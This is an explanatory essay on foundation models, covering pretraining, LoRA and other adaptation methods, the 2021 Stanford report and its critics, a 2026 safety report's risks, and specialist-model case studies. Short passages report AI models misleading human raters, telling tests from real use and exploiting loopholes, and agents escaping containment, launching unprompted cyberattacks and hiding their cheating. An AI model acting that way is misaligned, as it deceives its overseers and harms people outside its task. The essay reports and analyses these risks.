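# How pretrained general-purpose models shift value and control in AI development

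## What is a foundation model, and how is one adapted?

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In its older form, each task got its own model. A team that wanted to sort radiology reports by urgency would collect reports, pay people to label them and train a model for that one task. A second team that wanted to summarise the same reports would start again with new labels and a new model. To make a foundation model, one organisation trains a large model on a very broad collection of data before anyone has settled what it will be used for. Other people then adapt that same model to sorting, summarising, translating, programming and many other tasks.

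A group of more than 100 people at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines it as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. Its examples were BERT, a language model that Google already used in its search engine; GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters; and CLIP, which links images to text. Parameters, or weights, are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it.

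### From raw data to a usable model

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. For a language model the exercise is prediction. The training program takes a passage of text, hides the next token (a word or a piece of one), and has the model give a probability to every token it could be. The program then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Written out, training pushes down the sum

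$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the true next token $x_t$ came as a surprise and small when the model expected it. BERT used a variant in which the missing word sits in the middle of a sentence, as in "I like ___ sprouts".

Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the training targets come from the data itself and nobody has to label anything. The main benefit is lower cost. Computer vision researchers had for years pretrained models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but the cost of labelling limited how much data they could use. Raw text doesn't have that limit. *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that by September 2025 the leading language models had more than a trillion weights and had been trained on tens of trillions of tokens.

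Learning to predict words can help a model write a medical summary through transfer learning, the reuse of what a model learned on one task for a different one. A model that predicts the next word of a discharge letter well has had to learn grammar, drug names and something about which symptoms go with which diagnoses, all of which is useful for other tasks. Transfer learning is decades old. Bommasani and colleagues say scale has made it newly powerful, and that scale required faster chips, far more data and the Transformer, a network design that makes good use of chips working in parallel. They put the turning point at about 2019, when language researchers stopped treating self-supervised models as one specialism among several and began to build almost everything on them.

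A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn it into an assistant or agent through post-training, a later round of training on much smaller datasets. Some of this training is supervised, using examples of good answers. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

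In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford described foundation models as unfinished "intermediary assets" that people should generally not use directly. This part of their account is now dated, because developers use post-training to do much of the finishing that the group expected others to do. Customers can use a 2026 assistant as soon as they get access to it.

### Ways to adapt a model, by the access they need

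Adaptation is any step that fits a foundation model to a task. Suppose a hospital wants a tool that turns recordings of consultations into draft clinical notes. Its options for adapting a model differ in how much access to the model they require.

Prompting is the least demanding method and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The hospital writes instructions, perhaps with two or three example notes, and sends them to the model with each transcript. It can do this through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers.

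Retrieval and tools need the same access to the model, plus some engineering by the hospital. In retrieval, ordinary software searches the patient's record and adds relevant passages, such as last month's blood results, to the prompt. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a drug-interaction checker. The model outputs a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the prompt.

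Fine-tuning goes further by training the model on additional examples, which changes its weights. In the API version, the hospital uploads pairs of transcripts and finished notes, and the developer trains a private variant on its own machines. The hospital pays to use this variant but never receives a copy, so it has access only as long as the developer offers it. In April 2024 OpenAI forecast that the vast majority of organisations would develop customised models. On 7 May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 remaining customers cannot start new jobs either, according to the timetable OpenAI gives its customers. Fine-tuned models already in service keep running until OpenAI retires the model they are based on, which for GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027. Other companies also offer fine-tuning, including Thinking Machines through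 its Tinker service.

If the hospital downloads an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can obtain under some licence, it can do the fine-tuning itself. Patient recordings can stay in the hospital, and no supplier can withdraw the fine-tuned model by switching off a server. But the hospital needs the hardware and people who know how to use it.

Distillation fits this order less neatly. A developer gives a strong model a large number of prompts and trains a second model to reproduce its answers, so that the second acquires some of the first's abilities. This requires no more access to the strong model than prompting does, although a developer who can also see the probabilities behind each answer has more information to train on. Distillation comes last because the developer also needs a second model whose weights can be trained, and ends up with a separate model that runs without the original.

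The simplest methods seem to be the most common in practice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 working agents, meaning systems in which a model carries out a series of steps with tools. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models without changing their weights. Five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for selected clients, and one used models trained by reinforcement learning. Seventeen relied on closed models. The case most similar to the invented hospital was a system that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks, always in that order.

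Their reasons had more to do with upkeep than quality. Teams told Pan and colleagues that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it whenever the base model changes. Model changes can also disrupt systems that rely on prompts. One team kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break workflows built around the old model's behavior. The interviews ran from April to November 2025 and began with the researchers' own professional contacts, so the figure of 14 out of 20 describes those teams but is a poor estimate for the whole market.

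### The arithmetic of cheap adaptation

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which for a large model is expensive. The best-known shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA replaces such a matrix $W$ with

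$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. Their product has the same shape as $W$, so the two can be added together, but it takes far fewer numbers to specify.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) includes a matrix size of 4,096 by 4,096 and a correction of rank 8. A matrix of that size holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.39% as many as the full matrix. The rank sets how many independent directions the correction can act in, and doubling it to 16 doubles the count to 131,072.

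LoRA greatly reduces the memory needed for training. Adam, a standard training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every number it trains, one of the gradient (the direction and size of the suggested change) and one of its square. For this matrix, full fine-tuning would need about 33.6 million averages, while LoRA needs 131,072. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. LoRA reduces storage even more. With rank 4 and corrections to only some of the matrices, the file for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions and the base model they share would therefore fit in about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

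The base model takes up nearly all of those 354 gigabytes, and LoRA's first limitation is that it does not make the base model smaller. A correction is useless without the matrix it corrects, so the hospital or its supplier still has to load and run the whole model for every note.

Computation also falls by far less than a factor of 256. By Thinking Machines' count, each training pass for an $N$ by $N$ matrix needs $N^2$ multiply-and-add steps to run the model forwards, $N^2$ to carry the error signal back through the matrix, and $N^2$ to work out how the weights should change. LoRA avoids only the last of these and adds $6NR$ steps for a correction of rank $R$. In the example, LoRA needs 33.8 million steps instead of 50.3 million, or about 67% as many. Someone still has to collect good notes to train on and check the model's output.

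Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets typical of post-training, but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of LoRA's correction. To match full fine-tuning, LoRA also had to correct every layer of the network. Hu and colleagues had corrected only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and this did noticeably worse in Thinking Machines' later tests.

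For reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough, because the training gives the model little information to store. One experiment used roughly 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt teaches the model one bit, right or wrong, the whole run supplies about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 correction to the 8-billion-weight model in that experiment has 3 million numbers in which to store them.

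Baseten (2025), a company with a commercial interest in the answer, tested something like the hospital's problem. It fine-tuned models to write clinical notes and found that LoRA at rank 8 and above equalled full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 had begun to score lower. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the models' weights and found that the two methods leave them with very different structure, so equal scores on note-writing are weak evidence of how the two models would behave on other tasks.

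### Five stages, and who can own them

Bommasani and colleagues divide the life of a foundation model into data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment. A different organisation can carry out each stage, though a large company may carry out all five.

Data creation happens long before the hospital has the idea for a note-taking tool. Doctors write textbooks, patients describe their symptoms on forums, and programmers publish code, hardly any of them with such a tool in mind. This stage is the hardest for a developer to bring in-house because it needs writing from a very large number of people. During curation, the next stage, the developer or a firm that supplies it with data decides what to collect and what to filter out. Even the most permissive web crawl involves some selection. The developer then does the training itself, including post-training, often on a cloud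 company's computers.

In the fourth stage, adaptation, the hospital's software team writes the prompts, connects the patient records and perhaps trains a LoRA correction on old notes. It may also add a rule that holds back any draft containing a dose nobody mentioned in the consultation. Bommasani and colleagues count such rules and filters as part of adaptation, and argue that good precautions at this stage can make a flawed model tolerable. The hospital could instead buy the finished tool from a software company or the model's developer, and the seller would then be responsible for this stage. The next stage is deployment, when people start using the tool. The hospital might begin with ten clinicians, require them to read and sign every note, and widen the trial if the notes prove reliable.

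If a note gives the wrong dose, the fault might lie in a bad web page, a filter that removed good medical text, post-training that rewarded confident answers, careless notes among the hospital's examples, or a clinician who signed the note without reading it. The hospital can inspect the last two. For the others, it depends on what the developer chooses or is required to disclose.

### Emergence and homogenization

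Much of the Stanford group's argument depends on two concepts, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behaviour comes out of training, "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Homogenization means that people building very different applications come to rely on the same methods, and eventually on the same models.

Bommasani and colleagues trace emergence and homogenization (the sharing of methods or models across applications) through three periods. With machine learning in the 1990s, the way to perform a task emerged from examples, and one learning algorithm could serve many applications. With deep learning after about 2010, the useful features of the data also emerged, so engineers no longer had to specify what an edge or a corner looks like, and many applications came to share one network design. With foundation models, whole functions emerge, and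 applications share the trained model itself. Their main example of emergence is in-context learning, the ability to take on a task from a description in the prompt. GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, had this ability, although its makers had neither trained for it specifically nor expected it. Other writers use "emergence" only for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, but Bommasani and colleagues' definition does not require abruptness.

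The group was worried about the combination of shared models and emergence. Improvements and defects in a shared model can both reach every application built on it. Emergence makes the defects hard to find in advance, because there is no design document to check the behaviour against. Only measurement can show how often adapted models inherit a given flaw and whether shared models lead to shared mistakes.

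### Neighbouring terms

*Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) describes foundation models as a strict superset of large language models, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Large language models are the most prominent kind, but there are also foundation models for images, speech, proteins and molecules. "Foundation model" describes what other people do with the model, whereas "language model" describes how developers make it. The group that chose the term also considered "pretrained model", but dropped it because it suggested that everything interesting happens after pretraining. They rejected "inframodel", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model" as well. They preferred "foundation" to "foundational" because a foundation can be shaky, as they thought the existing ones were.

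"General-purpose AI model" is a legal term from the European Union's AI Act. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* summarizes the definition as a model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into a variety of later systems. The term excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a foundation model still in the laboratory may not yet be a general-purpose AI model in law.

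The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. A protein model of the same size could be a foundation model by the Stanford definition and still fail this test, because it generates none of those things. The rule is not binding and allows exceptions in both directions. Adapting a model seldom creates a new one for legal purposes. In the Commission's reading, whoever modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training a LoRA correction on a hospital's old notes would use far less.

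## What opportunities and risks did the early reports see?

Bommasani and colleagues posted the report that introduced the term "foundation model" on 16 August 2021 and last revised it in July 2022. It came from an informal community of students, faculty and researchers that had formed at Stanford in March 2021. A different subset of the group wrote each of the 26 sections, and not every contributor holds every view in the report.

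The group expected people's choices to matter as much as the technology in determining who would gain from these models. Foundation models could spread prosperity widely because they are easy to adapt, but they could also concentrate ownership and power in the few organisations able to build them.

### What a shared model could offer

By 2021, according to Bommasani and colleagues, almost all the best language systems were adapted from a few models, such as BERT and T5. Sharing models spreads improvements, and Bommasani and Liang argued that it also lets researchers focus on reducing bias and improving robustness in a few models instead of repeating that work for each application. But an application benefits only once its deployer switches to the improved model.

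The group expected the largest gains in fields where examples are scarce or expensive. Labeling training data takes doctors and lawyers away from patients and clients, so a model that needs fewer labels saves expensive professional time. In education, Bommasani and colleagues thought many sources of data were too small to train a foundation model alone, but hoped developers could combine textbooks, diagrams and video lessons with data from the wider internet. Languages with little written text could also benefit, because a model trained on many languages applies some of what it learns from one to another. Cheap adaptation would also make it easier to build a prototype and test an idea.

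The economics section compares foundation models to the steam engine and electricity. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because they spread through the whole economy, keep improving and prompt other inventions. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that about 13% of US occupations have a primary task related to writing, with combined annual wages of over $675 billion. They also described a more profound but still speculative effect. If the models help people discover drugs or write new kinds of software, they could raise productivity's growth rate as well as its level.

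The evidence for all this was thin in 2021. The wage figure shows how much work the models might affect, not how much they would save. One measured gain the group cited, a 67% cut in the keystrokes needed to enter clinical concepts, came from a single autocomplete system for medical records. The group also warned that official productivity statistics would miss some of the benefits, which makes this part of its case harder to test.

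The group also did not assume that everyone would share in the gains. Technology tends to reduce demand for workers when it does their tasks, and to raise it when it assists them or creates new tasks. The group expected foundation models mostly to assist people in creative work because the models of the time had significant limitations when working alone, so that expectation weakens as the limitations shrink.

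### What could go wrong

Defects spread through a shared model just as improvements do. Bommasani and colleagues compared a flawed foundation model to a faulty part used in many makes of car. Drawing on earlier work on algorithmic monoculture, they also warned that the same people could be arbitrarily rejected wherever they applied. Such a flaw would be hard to detect, partly because someone who found it in an adapted model had no standard way to report it to the original developer. The group proposed public reports, so that a developer could notice when several applications had the same problem, and labels listing each adapted model's training data, foundation model and known weaknesses.

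A shared model is also an attractive target for attackers. Bommasani and colleagues called it a "high-leverage single point of failure". They noted that researchers had already shown that certain inputs could trigger harmful outputs and that models could memorise parts of their training data, including private information.

Pretraining needs so much data that it could encourage surveillance. If the organisation with the largest dataset in a field has an advantage, it has a reason to collect data aggressively, even where the law is unclear or people do not expect it. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of Clearview AI, which copied photographs from social media without consent to build facial recognition software and sold it to police departments. They also thought developers might write licences that give them data from every adapted product. Credit scoring already works somewhat like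 this, since lenders send information to central data brokers whenever they use the brokers' services.

Universities had lost some of their ability to study the leading models. Deep learning had encouraged researchers to publish their code and data, but OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API and to a limited pool of people. University researchers could download BERT, but few had the computers or engineers to train a similar model. Smaller models could not fully substitute for large ones, because abilities such as in-context learning had appeared only in large models. Outsiders can find defects in a finished model, but they may need to train new models at scale to learn how to prevent those defects.

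The group was concerned about decision rights, as it called them, as well as ownership. If a government agency runs its services on a company's model, the company takes over some of the agency's decisions, and citizens who want to contest them may find it harder to hold anyone accountable. The group compared the likely market to defence and semiconductor manufacturing, where very high capital costs leave room for only a few firms. It suggested that governments fund shared computing for researchers, as they had funded the Hubble Space Telescope.

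It also argued for releasing models, dividing possible misusers by what they could build. An organisation capable of large-scale disinformation or cyberwarfare could probably make a similar model anyway, so withholding one would achieve little. For people who could use a model but not build one, the group had in mind spam, fake reviews and cheating on tests, and it judged that independent auditing and new uses were worth more than preventing these harms. To reduce the danger, a neutral board could choose who received early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it after publishing unflattering results. Sastry (2021), in *Beyond “Release” vs. “Not Release”*, objected to treating release as a yes-or-no question, since there could be many options in between, including access through an API.

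### Three forecasts about who would build the models

Bommasani and colleagues made three predictions about competition, without dates or units. All three need some interpretation before anyone can check them.

The group expected that "the barrier to entry for developing them will continue to rise". The natural measure of that barrier is the cost of training a model as good as the best of its year. The cost of matching an older model is a poor test because it can fall while the cost of matching the current best rises. Even the starting cost is uncertain. The group cited an estimate of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3, while Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) gave a reported figure of $12 million.

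They also predicted that even startups such as OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs would find it difficult to compete with large technology companies, which had more infrastructure, users and data. The forecast would be wrong if companies like these built the leading models and won a large share of the revenue. But if they did so with a technology giant's money and computers, it would still be at least partly right about the importance of infrastructure. The report's ethics section, which had different authors, is not entirely consistent with this forecast. It lists venture-funded startups alongside technology giants and governments as the organisations most able to compete if scale proves decisive.

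The remaining forecast was that the gap between private models and those open to the community would "likely remain large if not grow". The gap could be measured in test scores or in how many months open models trail, but it is harder to decide which models count as open. The group was discussing volunteer projects such as EleutherAI and BigScience, which trained models themselves, but a wealthy company can also train a model in private and then publish the weights. Computing costs explain why volunteers would struggle, but not which models companies would choose to release. On that, the group said only that models trained on industry's proprietary data were unlikely to be released.

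### Steinhardt's objection

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt thought the group had identified the right two themes, emergence and homogenization, but did not pursue their consequences. His *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* defines emergence more narrowly, as a change in kind produced by a change in quantity, as when ice warms steadily and then melts. GPT-3 acquired some ability at arithmetic with only a 30-fold increase in model size, and other researchers found that similar abilities could appear just by training a model for longer.

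Dangers can also arrive this way. Steinhardt's first example was hacking, which could enable new kinds of misuse before anyone had time to respond. Another was deception by the models themselves. Developers increasingly trained models on human ratings, and a model can earn a high rating by doing well or by misleading the rater. Better planning and more awareness of its situation would make it easier for a model to mislead raters.

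Homogenization then slows the response. Once many products depend on the same models and data, replacing them is expensive. Developers had yet to fix even well-known harmful stereotypes. Steinhardt estimated from past cases that a new ability takes six months to five years to go from barely present to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to adapt. Steinhardt therefore wanted researchers to forecast future abilities and work on the dangers about ten years ahead.

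The criticism of the group's emphasis is fair, but its section on AI safety did discuss forecasting whether models would learn to deceive or plan strategically. Steinhardt added the argument about timing, which depends on abilities arriving quickly. A few examples from GPT-3 and small experiments could not show how often abilities would arrive that quickly.

### The dispute over the name

The name attracted criticism almost immediately, partly because of its timing. In December 2020 Google had fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper about large language models. Stanford held a workshop on foundation models the following August, and Tech Brew reported that some researchers saw the new term as a way to give the same technology a clean slate.

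Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, objected that a foundation has to be reliable. Programmers can write a web browser because the operating system underneath stores and retrieves files almost perfectly. GPT-3 was much less reliable. When they gave it a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. They also complained that the group assumed future progress would solve the problems it listed, without explaining how. Some of their examples are now out of date. They wrote that foundation models had "no natural way to interface with databases", but models now routinely use tools to do this.

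The computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik objected to the implied claim about AI research as a whole. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) liked the method of training a large general model and then fine-tuning it, which he had helped pioneer in vision. But he believed that intelligence develops through perception and action in a physical world. Language models had neither, so he called them "castles in the air", although useful ones. He thought companies had good reason to invest in them, but universities should spread their efforts over many approaches because nobody knows where the next breakthrough will come from.

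Others thought the framing made the models seem inevitable. The linguist Emily Bender asked whether "don't" was a possible answer to the workshop's questions about how to use them. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, argued that wider access to computing could increase the power of the few companies that control it. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that the industry's dominance of AI research leaves critical researchers in a precarious position both inside and outside universities. Her criticism challenges the Stanford group's remedy as well as its vocabulary, because the group relied on universities to provide independent guidance.

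In their reply, Bommasani and Liang said they neither claimed nor believed that these models alone were the foundation of AI. They agreed with Malik that perception and interaction matter, but said foundation models could learn from more than text. CLIP already used images, and another model, MERLOT, used videos with transcribed speech. They said the current path was not inevitable and called for less concentration of power in large companies. The original report also discussed when developers should refuse to build a model, which partly answers Bender.

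Bommasani and Liang accepted that a new name might bury earlier criticism of language models, but thought it made the criticism more serious, since a flaw matters more in a model that other systems depend on. Their reply is clear about what the group meant, but less convincing on whether the attention to foundation models would draw money and people away from other research. They said that it need not, and described ways to combine these models with other methods, but they had no evidence about funding.

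### What a 2026 report added and left out

Governments started the *International AI Safety Report* series after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, using research published before December 2025. Sastry was in the writing group, as was Bommasani, the Stanford report's first author. In this edition, the term "general-purpose AI" is broad enough to include models that predict the structure of proteins.

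The table compares their eight risks with the contents of the 2021 report.

| Risk in the 2026 edition | Place in the 2021 report | Evidence according to Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | Section on misuse | Many documented scams, blackmail attempts and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common they are |
| Influence and manipulation | Section on misuse | AI content can match human writing at changing beliefs in experiments; real use exists but is not widespread |
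| Cyberattacks | Discussion of release | An AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in one competition using real software; criminals and state-linked groups use AI |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No section of its own | Several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices |
| Reliability | Sections on robustness and evaluation | Models invent information, write faulty code and give misleading advice |
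| Loss of control | Section on AI safety and alignment | Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes, but lacked the abilities needed to escape human control |
| Labour market | Section on economics | No effect on total employment; signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing |
| Human autonomy | No section of its own | Early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking |

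The entry on biological weapons weakens the group's 2021 argument for release. The group had assumed that people unable to build a model could do only limited harm with someone else's. That assumption would no longer hold if a model could help a novice make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues do not say that any model has done so, and it is still hard to judge how much the need for materials limits novices. They note that developers cannot recall open-weight models and that users can remove the safeguards more easily, but they also describe large benefits for researchers and organisations with few resources.

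The report partly supports Marcus and Davis on reliability. Models had become far more capable since 2021, but developers still could not reduce failures to the level that many high-stakes uses require. The Stanford group hoped that models would assist people in creative work. Weaker demand for new writers is evidence against that hope, but it is early evidence from a few occupations.

The table is most out of date on loss of control. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026 by the report's chair, described AI agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks without being told to, and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Steinhardt had predicted both hacking and deception, but had expected people to do the hacking. The incidents don't meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires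 that there be no clear way to regain control, but they make it harder to treat the risk as a matter for theory and laboratory tests alone.

Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had discussed. They left broader social effects to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. That panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, including economic effects, the environment and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

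None of the eight risk sections in the 2026 edition is about who owns the models or what happens when many services depend on the same one, although both were central to the Stanford report. Competition authorities have studied ownership in their own reports.

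## Where does capability come from once a model is shared?

An AI product's abilities come from pretraining, the developer's post-training and whatever the deployer adds, such as instructions, tools, private data or further training. A deployer that adds little has less bargaining power because it is easy to replace.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

The best way to separate these contributions is to change one while holding the others fixed. Running many models in one application shows how much the model matters, and running one model in several applications shows how much the application does. Software engineering offers unusually good evidence of both kinds, mostly because of Cursor, a programming tool whose developer sells access to many companies' models and also trains its own.

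Cursor tests models on CursorBench, a set of tasks from real sessions in its product. In version 3.2, which covers models from about mid-2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 66.7% at the "high" effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 58.4% and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 51.5%. Switching between these models changed the score by up to 15 points. But OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 37.6% at its lowest effort setting to 61.1% at its highest, with the same weights. Capability therefore also comes from computation at inference, and if a comparison ignores this, a model can appear better only because it worked for longer.

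The application's contribution comes largely from its harness, the software that gives a model instructions and tools and carries out its commands. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists models' scores in Cursor's harness beside the scores their developers reported. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing bugs in public code, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness, while Moonshot reported 73.0%. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, GLM-5 scored 59.6% in Cursor's harness, while its developer reported 56.2%. These gaps are only a rough measure of the harness's effect because other settings also differed. For example, Cursor asked models to solve the issue without advising them to run tests.

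Harness work also matters for the strongest models. Cursor credited part of Claude Fable 5.2's CursorBench score to better prompts and harness changes, according to Anthropic's documentation as reported by LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results.

The contributions of pretraining and post-training are harder to separate, because outsiders usually have no pretrained-only version of a closed model to test and because the two stages interact. Cursor's researchers showed this interaction with a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. They continued its pretraining on code with a small, medium or large amount of computation, then gave all three versions the same later training. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning. Three versions of one model are weak evidence for a general law, but they show that better pretraining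 can make the same later training more effective. A statement like "pretraining supplies 70% of the ability" therefore has no clear meaning.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes a model use existing ones more reliably. One test is to give the model $K$ attempts at each problem and count a success if any attempt works. If training only made good answers more frequent, the average score should rise while this best-of-$K$ score stayed flat. In Cursor's training run, both rose. The company concluded that the model could now reach more correct solutions. This is plausible, but a solution that the original model found once in ten thousand attempts would also look new in a test with a small $K$.

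### Specialists in finance and medicine

BloombergGPT is an early and much-cited example of a specialist model competing with general ones. Wu, Irsoy and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg introduced the 50-billion-parameter language model in 2023. They trained it from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text, much of it from the company's archives, and 345 billion tokens of general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

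Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that require calculations over several turns of conversation about a financial report, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 also did better at judging the sentiment of financial news, while BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial agreements. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, so the comparison cannot show which of GPT-4's advantages mattered. On the first two tasks, though, they outweighed the benefit of BloombergGPT's training data, half of which was financial text.

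Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in medicine. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, they compared medical language models with the exact general models each was built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits the medical model can make the general model look worse than it is. When the prompt contained three worked examples, the medical models were significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons on medical questions, tied in 49.8% and worse in 38.2%. In most comparisons, the extra medical training produced no measurable improvement, probably because the general models had already been trained on much of the same published medicine.

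Developers of general models cannot collect hospital records from the web. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of models pretrained on 80 billion tokens from the records of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and 627 billion tokens from the internet. The researchers then built a test from 668,331 clinical notes, with five tasks: predicting readmission within 30 days, death within 30 days, length of stay, other illnesses and whether an insurer would deny the claim.

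The study measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Guessing gives 50%. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialist models did poorly, scoring between 36.6% and 71.7%, on every task except predicting death. After fine-tuning, the one-billion-weight Lang1 beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75%. It also beat general models without fine-tuning, up to 671 times its size, by 1.66% to 23.66%.

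The comparison with other fine-tuned models is fairer, but it shows only a modest gain, and most of Lang1's training data was ordinary web text. Still, the hospital got better predictions from a model small enough to run cheaply. The predictions depended on how the hospital's own patients and insurers behave, and questions like that suit a specialist model much better than a medical exam does.

Law may resemble the hospital case. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, attribute general models' weaknesses in law and healthcare to confidential data that developers cannot get. Their example is CoCounsel, a legal assistant. Lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions to fine-tune it. The paper doesn't test the explanation, and the effort spent on the data doesn't show how much the data improved CoCounsel's answers.

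### Speech recognition for languages with little data

In 2021, the Stanford group hoped mainly that shared pretraining would help where examples are scarce. Speech recognition is a good test, because most languages have very few transcribed recordings.

In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues at Meta (2023) pretrained a model on about 500,000 hours of speech in more than 1,400 languages, without transcripts. The model learned to identify hidden stretches of sound from the sound around them. The team then fine-tuned it on transcribed readings of the New Testament, averaging 32 hours per language. The finished system could transcribe 1,107 languages. On the 54 languages used to compare it with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, it made fewer than half as many word errors, although Whisper was trained on far more transcribed speech.

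This strongly supports the 2021 claim. But Whisper also covers all 54 languages, so the comparison leaves out the languages with the least data. A system that learned from scripture read aloud may also struggle with a noisy phone call or a conversation at a clinic. And communities still needed someone to record and transcribe those 32 hours.

### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Most of the deployers that Pan and colleagues interviewed did not change their models' weights, but Cursor did for Composer 2, which it released in March 2026. Cursor compared several downloadable models and chose Kimi K2.5, partly for how well it predicted Cursor's own code and partly for how efficiently it ran. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, responded to reports about Composer 2's origin with a statement, quoted by Willison (2026),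 that confirmed Kimi K2.5 was the foundation and described an authorised commercial partnership.

Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on software tasks, giving the model the same tools it would have in the product. Unlike LoRA, this updated all the weights.

The rewards also reflected Cursor's view of what programmers find annoying. There were penalties for making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished, and for taking too long over easy requests. For the latter, the company subtracted

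$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and $k$ and $q$ set the curve's shape. With $k=1$ and $q=2$, for example, the first unit of effort costs 0.5 and the tenth less than 0.01. An extra minute therefore counts heavily against a quick edit and hardly at all against a long project.

In Cursor's harness, all this raised the score on CursorBench from 36.0% to 61.3%, with smaller gains on public tests of 14.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Measured against Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5, the SWE-bench Multilingual gain is only 0.7 points. Much of the improvement on that test may have come from teaching the model to work well in Cursor's harness, which is useful to Cursor's customers but is weak evidence of better programming ability elsewhere.

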